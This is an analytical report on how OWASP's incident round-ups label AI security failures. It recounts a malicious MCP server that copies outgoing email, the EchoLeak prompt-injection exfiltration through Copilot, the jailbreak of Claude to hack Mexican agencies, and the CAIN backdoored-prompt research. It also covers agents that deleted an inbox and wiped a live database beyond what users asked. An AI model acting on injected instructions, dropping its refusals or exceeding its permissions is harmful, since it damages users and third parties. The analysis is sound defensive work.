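**postmark-mcp.** Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. A developer with no connection to Postmark published an MCP server called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the service. The first fifteen versions worked as expected. In September 2025 the developer released another with one extra line of code, which sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. The agent's user would have seen nothing unusual, and an inspection when the server was first installed would have found nothing either. One-time checks have the same weakness against poisoned tool descriptions.

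Koi Security discovered the change and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and that the server could have copied thousands of emails a day. Koi reached the first figure by assuming that about a fifth of some 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use. Automated systems also download packages, so the true number could be much lower. The developer removed the package from npm, a public library of JavaScript software, but copies already installed kept working until their owners deleted them. The Agentic Top 10 cites the case under supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04). In OODA Loop's *The Real-World Attacks Behind OWASP Agentic AI Top 10*, Koi says the list cites two of its discoveries.

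### From cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of harm can happen, and a good account of the events shows where someone could have stopped it. However common such failures are, the incidents involving Yue's inbox and Lemkin's database are evidence against relying on instructions where a permission limit would work.

The round-ups don't give the figures needed to calculate how often agents cause harm, such as how many people gave an agent access to their email or how many commands agents ran on live databases. If ten times as many people used agents this year as last year, and agents deleted ten times as many inboxes, each agent would be as dangerous as before.

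Even the first number is uncertain, because it depends on what people notice and publish. People discovered the LiteLLM malware because its author made a programming mistake, and better-written malware might have run unnoticed for weeks. Yue's incident is known because she chose to describe it publicly, despite the embarrassment. The Meta incident became public because a journalist reported it, and journalists don't follow most companies' internal forums.

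*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of attacks in which the attackers used AI, illustrates the difficulty on a larger scale. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 reported attacks since January 2023: 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. AI reportedly did part of the attack work itself in 13 of the 80 attacks from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. Some of this growth is probably real, since the tools have become far more capable, but security companies and journalists have also been looking harder for AI. According to the database's introduction, its counts show "what got noticed and written up". Only 57 of the 289 attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers, and the editors grade 33 as suspected.

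None of the six harmful incidents in the Q1 2026 issue began with an indirect prompt injection like EchoLeak, although OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk. Six cases chosen by editors are too few to show that this ranking is wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes the ranking to practitioners, who may be judging what could happen as well as what has happened.

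## How well the category labels fit the incidents

A label in a round-up is useful if it leads readers to the right part of OWASP's advice, but many labels in the 2025 issues don't. In the 2026 issues, OWASP is clearer about which lists it uses, but it still applies them to some incidents they don't really cover.

### The two 2025 issues

The first issue has 13 labels across its six entries. Three are LLM01, which means prompt injection in every edition of the list. Nine use the 2023–24 numbering, and one, "LLM04: Data Poisoning", uses the 2025 numbering. OWASP printed a recognisable name beside each code, so readers can still tell which category the editors meant.

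The only label with a 2025 number is in an entry about a phishing fraud against a town in Maine, next to two labels from the older list. It is a poisoning label, and it is wrong for this incident. OWASP justifies it by saying that the fraudsters probably collected public information about the town to make their emails convincing, but that means they only read the information and didn't tamper with it.

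The labels in the second issue are harder to decode. Its 14 entries have 30 labels, and 12 of these pair a number with a name that doesn't match it in any edition.

| Label in the Q2 2025 issue | Entries | Match with the official lists |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01: Prompt Injection | 4 | Every edition |
| LLM02: Indirect Prompt Injection | 2 | None; belongs under LLM01 |
| LLM03: Training Data Leakage | 1 | None |
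| LLM04: Training Data Poisoning | 2 | 2023–24 name, 2025 number |
| LLM04: AI-Generated Disinformation | 1 | None; closest to Misinformation, LLM09 in 2025 |
| LLM05: Model Output Trust | 2 | None; closest to Overreliance, LLM09 in 2023–24 |
| LLM07: Insecure Plugin Design | 3 | 2023–24 |
| LLM07: Insufficient Authentication | 1 | None |
| LLM08: Insecure Third-Party Integration | 3 | None; closest to the supply chain category |
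| LLM09: Overreliance (wording varies) | 11 | 2023–24; LLM09 is Misinformation in 2025 |

Overreliance means trusting a model's output without checking it, as when a programmer installs a software package that a chatbot recommended without checking that it is genuine. Few of the eleven entries with this label describe anything similar. Four involve AI-generated material passed off as real: cloned voices used against banks' voice authentication systems in Hong Kong, imitations of Sony's artists, automated phone calls by a system named ViKing, and messages from someone impersonating the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. These four describe deception by an outsider rather than too much trust in a model that someone chose to use.

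In another four entries, nobody relied on a model's output: DeepSeek's open database, its transfer of South Korean users' data, the flaw in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and a wave of attacks with stolen passwords. OWASP justifies the overreliance label for the Nvidia flaw on the grounds that the software trusted data without verifying it. By that standard, almost any security failure would count as overreliance. The last three entries are prompt injections, in which overreliance was at most a secondary cause.

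Overreliance would appear to be the main AI risk of spring 2025 from a count of the codes in this issue. No entry is labelled as sensitive information disclosure, although at least six of the 14 describe data reaching someone who should not have had it.

The labels fit poorly partly because the template calls for LLM categories even when the failure has little to do with a language model. Researchers got into McDonald's hiring system by guessing a password, which would also have worked on a system without AI. The editors labelled this "LLM07: Insufficient Authentication", a category that does not exist. They handled the problem better in the first issue, which included caveats that the second lacks. There they wrote that stolen credentials were outside the LLM list and that a voice-cloning fraud was "not directly an LLM-based system exploit".

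### Relabelling EchoLeak

OWASP gave two labels, "LLM02: Indirect Prompt Injection" and "LLM09: Overreliance on AI Content Approvals", to EchoLeak, an attack that could extract a company's data through an email to a Microsoft 365 Copilot user. The first label describes the attack correctly but has the wrong number. The second fits badly because the user never had a chance to approve or refuse anything.

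These codes fit better:

| List | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Top 10, 2025 | LLM01 Prompt Injection | Instructions in an outsider's email controlled the model |
| LLM Top 10, 2025 | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | The model put internal data into its answer |
| LLM Top 10, 2025 | LLM05 Improper Output Handling | The employee's software loaded an image address that the model had written, and so sent the data out |
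| Agentic Top 10 | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | The email replaced the employee's question with the attacker's goal |

LLM05, improper output handling, makes the most practical difference. OWASP's advice in the entry is to filter the input, separate sources, require explicit commands from users and educate staff. None of this would stop software from automatically loading an address that a model has written, which was the last step of the attack and a comparatively easy one to block. In the 2026 edition, improper output handling is LLM10. It now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide from Invicti, which sells application security tools.

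Two other categories are arguable. LLM08, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, could apply because Copilot found the email by searching the employee's mail, but the attack did not depend on a fault in the search, which correctly returned a relevant-looking email. Copilot could also read so much that this might count as excessive agency (LLM06), but employees want an assistant that can read their files, and the attack did not require Copilot to be able to change or send anything.

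The editors could not have used the agentic code ASI01 in July 2025, because OWASP did not publish its list of agentic categories until that December. OWASP then used EchoLeak as an example of ASI01. Copilot had much less independence than an agent that runs commands, but it chose what to retrieve, and the attacker controlled what it did with the results.

### The 2026 issues and the Mexican breach

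The Q1 2026 issue pairs codes from the 2025 LLM list with codes from the Agentic Top 10. Paired codes can describe different parts of an incident. In the Vertex AI scenario, for example, excessive agency describes how the platform was set up, while identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) describes what an attacker could do as a result.

The Q3 issue switches to the 2026 LLM list, as OWASP notes in its summary, so anyone comparing codes across the year has to convert them. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese technology forum, reported that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August 2026. The new edition was already on another page of the site. A reader who looked up LLM03 on the main page would have found the 2025 category, supply chain risks, instead of excessive agency.

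The category labels are harder to apply to the Mexican breach, because the attack on the agencies did not go through any AI system of their own. Claw Times reported that OWASP labelled the breach as excessive agency (LLM06), sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) and tool misuse (ASI02).

The usual remedies for excessive agency are to remove tools, narrow permissions and require a person's approval. The Mexican agencies could not have done any of this, because the attacker was running Claude. Claude also had no more power than the attacker's task required. It ran commands on government networks, as the attacker wanted.

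Even if Anthropic is the party at fault, the label does not fit well. Claude executed thousands of commands on government networks, according to the account that the security expert Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. One could argue that a coding assistant should not be able to do that on networks its user has no right to enter. But an assistant can't easily tell an authorised security test from a break-in, and programmers find it useful because it has permission to run commands. The failure was that Claude stopped refusing, which is a jailbreak. OWASP classes jailbreaks as prompt injection (LLM01), the only label that would have fitted well, but did not use it here. Its first issue had used LLM01 for Storm-2139, a criminal group that removed the safeguards from stolen Azure OpenAI accounts.

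The other two labels do not fit much better. Sensitive information disclosure normally covers data that a model or its application reveals, but this data came from ordinary government databases. Tool misuse is closer, since Claude did use tools to cause harm. However, that category mainly covers agents that use legitimate tools against the interests of the people who deployed them, and Claude was doing what its user wanted.

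*AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the case by the role AI played, as a tool a hacker used to carry out a cyberattack. This is less specific than a Top 10 code, but it does not imply a fault in the agencies' own AI. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, would be more helpful for classifying the techniques used against the agencies. An appendix to the 2026 LLM list links the list's categories to ATT&CK and eight other frameworks.

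The "excessive agency" label fits the incidents without an attacker much better. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent could delete emails even though she had asked only for suggestions, and Replit's agent could wipe a live database during work on unfinished software. The usual remedies for excessive agency would have prevented the damage in both cases.

### Errors in the record

At least two entries in the Q2 2025 issue present research papers as incidents, and even a correct category label is of little use if the incident did not happen as described.

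CAIN, an algorithm Viet Pham and Thai Le described in a May 2025 paper, writes system prompts that make a model give false or harmful answers to chosen questions, such as whom to vote for, and behave normally otherwise. An attacker could share such a prompt online and wait for developers to adopt it. The researchers tested CAIN on several models but did not report that anyone had used it against the public. OWASP still lists it as an incident, with a date, a location ("Global") and the spread of misinformation as its final impact. The label LLM01 (prompt injection) is defensible, though copying a malicious prompt from a website is also a supply chain problem.

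Researchers in Portugal built ViKing, a system for automated voice phishing, and published their paper on it in September 2024. In a controlled experiment with 240 participants, the system persuaded many of them to reveal information. OWASP presents this experiment as real crime, dating it to April 2025, listing financial institutions among the affected organisations and writing that the calls led to unauthorised access to personal and financial information.

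The third doubtful entry describes a theft of about $25 million in Hong Kong in March 2025, in which criminals supposedly used cloned voices to get past the voice authentication of several banks. OWASP names none of the banks. The most likely source is the early 2024 fraud against Arup, a British engineering company. An employee in Arup's Hong Kong office transferred HK$200 million, about $25 million, after a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues.

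The March 2025 entry has the same city and sum as the Arup fraud. But the Arup fraud took place more than a year earlier, used video as well as voices, and deceived an employee, whereas OWASP describes criminals defeating a bank's security system. The entry also describes a different event from the Hong Kong fraud in the first issue, in which a merchant lost $18.5 million in January 2025 after receiving fake voice messages on WhatsApp. Unless a separate bank theft went almost unreported, the March 2025 entry is a garbled version of the Arup fraud, and its advice about voice authentication addresses something that did not happen there.

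These errors may have arisen because the editors drafted entries with a chatbot. The second issue's description of Skynet, a piece of malware, ends with the stray text "Check Point Research+1Adversa+1", which looks like source labels copied from a ChatGPT web search answer. Chatbot drafting would help to explain the plausible category names that do not exist, but the stray text does not prove that a model wrote the rest.

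*AI Hacking Incidents*, the database of attacks in which the attackers used AI, grades the evidence for each attack, which the round-ups do not. "Confirmed" requires a statement from the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as recovered prompts. "Strong" means that a credible security company inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code, and "suspected" covers thin or second-hand evidence. Of 289 attacks, 146 are confirmed and 110 are strong. CAIN and ViKing would not qualify for the database, since neither was an attack. The grades apply only to the use of AI, so an attack can be "confirmed" while the amount of stolen data remains in dispute, as it does in Mexico.

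### The incident data behind the 2026 LLM Top 10

The round-ups are too small and selective to use for ranking risks. The first four issues have 34 entries in total. For the 2026 LLM Top 10, OWASP collected 7,714 reported incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. The community's vote counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incident data for 25%. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's announcement that this tested the community's expertise against real incidents.

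The vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data, so it moved up from ninth to seventh. The authors' explanation is that a wrong answer now does more damage because programs act on it. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist, wasting three hours of an engineer's time.

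Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have fallen out of the top ten if the ranking had used incident data alone. The paper attributes this to a "defense effect", in which developers know about prompt injection and work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases.

The weighting may not fully explain why prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP took a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection, which was first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. According to Invicti, the vote and the data fully agreed only on sensitive information disclosure. If that category was second in both, it would score 2 and take first place. OWASP may instead have averaged something like shares of the vote, which would make a large lead count for more. But Invicti calls the defense effect the main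 reason that prompt injection stayed first, which suggests that OWASP's judgement also played a part.

Defenses are a plausible explanation for the low count of prompt injection incidents, but the count alone does not prove that they work. That would take evidence that attackers try prompt injection often and usually fail. The count could be low for at least two other reasons. Vulnerability databases are built for software flaws that a vendor can fix, and a model's tendency to follow instructions in a document is often not recorded as one. A successful injection may also be categorized by its result. EchoLeak, for example, could count as a disclosure of sensitive information. If each incident went into a single category, choosing it by cause rather than result could change the ranking considerably.

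The word "incident" is also misleading, because a vulnerability database lists many flaws that nobody has ever used in an attack. The large collection therefore can't show which risks hurt the most people, and neither can the round-ups, which mix demonstrations with real harm.

Another OWASP report, the 2026 edition of *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, seems to contradict this. It draws on CVEs, vendors' advisories and breach reports, and Help Net Security covered it under the headline *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The two findings can both be true. An agent reads more material from strangers than a simple chatbot does and can do more harm when it follows malicious instructions, so prompt injection could cause most agent failures while remaining a small share of all recorded flaws in LLM applications. However, the article opens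 with the compromise of LiteLLM, which was a supply chain attack.

Excessive agency's rise from sixth to third has stronger support, from both the voters and the data. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, said in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and the record agreed most clearly on this category. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Invicti read the data similarly.

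### Criticism of the lists and the case for a short digest

One criticism is that the lists have not kept up with how people use AI. Invicti says misinformation, in seventh place, is probably still ranked too low. It also says the 2025 category of system prompt leakage, which OWASP has since replaced, is too narrow because a model's hidden input also includes tool descriptions and retrieved company policies.

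Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, observes that a new European reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026, has a different focus from the lists. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. These reports should help to separate flaws that attackers use from flaws that researchers have only found. They will help less with cases like the OpenClaw inbox deletion, where there may be no vulnerability to report.

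OWASP argues that a short digest gives busy readers a clear summary of each incident, with its impact, the relevant risks and what to do next. It has never promised a complete record. This is a good answer to complaints about missing incidents. A security team that reads eight short entries and then checks its agents' permissions has benefited, and a database of 7,714 incidents would not have helped it more. But the short format does not excuse the errors in the entries that OWASP did choose. An editor could check every code in the longest issue, which has 14 entries, against the official list in less than an hour.
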